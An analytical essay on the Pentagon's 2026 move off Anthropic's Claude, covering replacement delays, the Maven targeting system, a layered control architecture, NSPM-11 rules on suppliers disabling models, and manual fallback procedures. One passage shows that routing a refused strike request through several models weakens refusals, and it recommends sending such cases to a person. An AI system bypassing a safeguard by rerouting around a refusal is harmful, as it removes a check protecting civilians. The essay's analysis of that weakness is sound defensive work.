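Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months, because people were estimating different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a different model was simple. Defense One's sources expected at least three months, and perhaps more than twelve, because operators would have to rearrange the data they fed in, work out again how to share it with intelligence agencies, and check that the new model worked as expected. A contractor told Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

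Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, the targeting system, as well as change its model, because people had used Claude's coding tool to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. Other staff stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The withdrawal took just over seven months and missed the Pentagon's own deadline of late August. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

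Accounts conflict on whether Maven had already moved off Claude. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said that Claude was part of Maven and was still in use in operations against Iran the week before the announcement. Michael had a reason to make the change look quick, but the BBC's sources were anonymous. Both accounts could be partly right if Maven's main functions moved early and some workflows did not.

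The work that continued with Claude included research and intelligence analysis. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the BBC's report, Claude and other language models in Maven helped identify possible targets from satellite images and drone video, and helped write one-page reports for superiors.

Some users returned to older tools. An official told Air Force Times that staff were searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel, a job Claude used to do. Others delayed the change or prepared to go back to Claude, hoping the dispute would end. Opinions of the substitutes varied. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer OpenAI models to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, while a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

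Much of what would help judge the episode is not public. The Pentagon has not said how many staff hours the change took, whether strikes slowed, how it tested the new models, or whether their recommendations were better or worse. It is also unknown whether any command had rehearsed working without a language model.

The withdrawal was also an easy test of dependence, because staff had months of warning and the old model kept working while engineers installed the new ones. A data centre failure, like Amazon's in October 2025, comes without warning. The episode is good evidence that Claude was hard to replace, but it provides little evidence of how well a headquarters would manage on its first day without any model.

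### Keeping control outside the model

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the dispute to argue that a state should own everything around the model. They worry that a supplier can shape military decisions without giving an order, for example by building refusals into the model, changing its version, or threatening to withdraw it. Only the second of their six proposed layers would contain suppliers' models. The last column below illustrates what would have to change if one of those models were replaced.

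| Layer | What it does | Work when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Records where each image or report came from and how reliable it is | None |
| Models | Produce summaries, warnings and options | Install and test the new model |
| Orchestration | Chooses a model or fallback for each task and puts the answers into a common format | Write a translator for the new model's answers |
| Constraints | Applies the military's own rules and sends doubtful cases to people | Check that the thresholds still make sense |
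| Authorisation | Stops any serious action until a designated person approves it | None |
| Audit | Logs the model, its version, the prompts and what people decided | Record the date of the change |

This is a sensible division of labour. The common format resembles the typed actions described earlier, and it keeps the rest of the software from depending on one supplier's habits. Wei and Shu also make the useful suggestion that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification, a test the Pentagon would have struggled to pass in February 2026.

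However, the paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Wei and Shu keep their internal methods secret, so nobody else can test them. They call for degraded modes but don't describe the procedures. Palantir also supplies much of what they want the state to own, since its software connects the models to the data and to their users. Changing the model would not remove this dependence on Palantir.

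Their routing could weaken a safeguard. Suppose a model refuses to draft a strike on what may be a clinic, and the software passes the job to the next model. If each model independently refuses 90% of such requests, a single model lets through 10%, but a router that tries three in turn lets through 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The router should send the request and the refusal to a person before it tries another company's model.

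### The same format with different advice

A common format ensures that software can read a new model's answer, but not that the answer will match the old model's. The three models in Drinkall's simulated conflicts, for example, differed widely in how many civilian targets they chose.

Numbers can be especially misleading. Suppose the format has a field for confidence, and any target scored above 0.8 goes to the front of the queue. If 10% of the old model's targets above that score are wrong, compared with 30% of the new model's, the switch triples the share of wrong targets at the front, even though both models fill in the field correctly and the rule hasn't changed.

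Two equally accurate models can also disagree often. If each labels 90% of buildings correctly as military or civilian, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of them (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). At 400 targets a day, the choice of supplier would determine how about 72 of them are labeled.

Experience with the old model may not help users catch its replacement's errors. Users learn by trial and error which answers to check twice. Kahn worries that after a change they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The same can happen if a company updates its model without telling anyone.

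Running both models on the same cases for a few weeks would expose many of these differences before the old one is withdrawn. Staff could concentrate on the targets where the two disagree. This would mean paying for two models, and it would not catch mistakes that both share. The Pentagon had seven months to do it but hasn't said whether it did.

### Who may switch a model off

Trump responded to the dependence with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which he signed on 5 June 2026. It gives the military and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying rules so they can quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. They must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

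Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, but they can grant waivers of up to a year. The campaign group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

The case for the rule is strong during a battle. If troops rely on a model to warn them of incoming rockets, its maker should not be able to turn it off over a policy disagreement. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

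But an outside party may be the first to learn that a model is faulty. A supplier sees its model fail for other customers and, unlike the officials who ignored the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, it isn't under pressure to get through the night's list of targets. If a supplier discovers that an update makes its model misread some map coordinates but needs permission to stop the model, strikes may keep hitting the wrong places while it waits.

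The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* bans disabling a system "without prior approval", so the government could approve certain emergency stops in advance. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action, but it doesn't specify who should have that ability. A supplier may still hesitate to use an agreed stop if it fears a second use will look like a pattern of defiance.

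One solution is to treat faults and policy disputes differently. If the supplier found a fault, it would call a government official who could suspend the model at once and switch staff to the fallback. The official would be outside the command using the model, since that command has the most reason to keep using it. In a policy dispute, the supplier could withdraw the model only after a long notice period.

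Anthropic's objection is difficult to handle because it concerned both a technical fault and policy. Amodei said that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took this as a company setting military policy. No procedure will remove that disagreement, but it would matter less if a headquarters could work for a while without any one model. A stop is much easier to allow when it slows work for an afternoon than when it leaves troops without warning of an attack.

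### A fallback that staff can use

Having several suppliers helps when one leaves, but not if Maven itself fails, the network to the data centre goes down, or all the models read the same corrupted database. A headquarters needs a way to work without a language model in those cases.

It would need older software that can still show the map, the sensor feeds and the no-strike list, on equipment that doesn't rely on the same cloud. It would also need a shorter target list, so a commander can decide in advance which targets come first, such as launchers that threaten a town, and which can wait, such as most buildings. Staff have to know how to build a target file by hand, and they need a written procedure they have practised. As the Patriot case suggests, the procedure also has to cover the return to normal. Staff should redo from the start any files the model had half finished.

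All this lowers throughput. Suppose 30 analysts work ten hours a day, and each takes ten minutes to prepare a file with a model but two hours without one. Together they finish 1,800 files a day with the model and 150 without it. The ratio of twelve to one comes from an official who told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems. That was one person's estimate about office work, so the ratio for targeting may be very different.

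Losing only the language models should do less damage. Even without them, Maven could reportedly process more targets a day than US forces struck on an average day in the first month of the Iran war. Commanders would not run out of targets, though they would have fewer to choose from and would miss some that move.

Practice also reduces output on days when the model is available. If each analyst spends one working day in 20 on manual work, the headquarters loses 5% of its capacity, or 90 files a day. Suppose this practice raises output without the model from 50 files a day to 150. Counting files alone, the practice is worthwhile only if the model is missing on nearly half of all days, which no commander would expect.

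That count undervalues practice because it measures output before review and treats all files as equally useful. On a day without the model, the extra 100 files would be the most urgent ones. On a normal day, a headquarters that can properly review 300 targets would hardly notice whether it had 1,800 files or 1,710.

Analysts could also practise on real targets by building the file by hand before they see the model's version. Thirty analysts doing five files each a month would produce 150 monthly comparisons, and each mismatch would be worth reviewing, whether the analyst or the model was wrong.

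Staff currently have more incentive to use AI than to practise working without it. One official told Vincent about an order that staff run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. A day of manual practice would also lower the usage figures that Hegseth asks for in his strategy.
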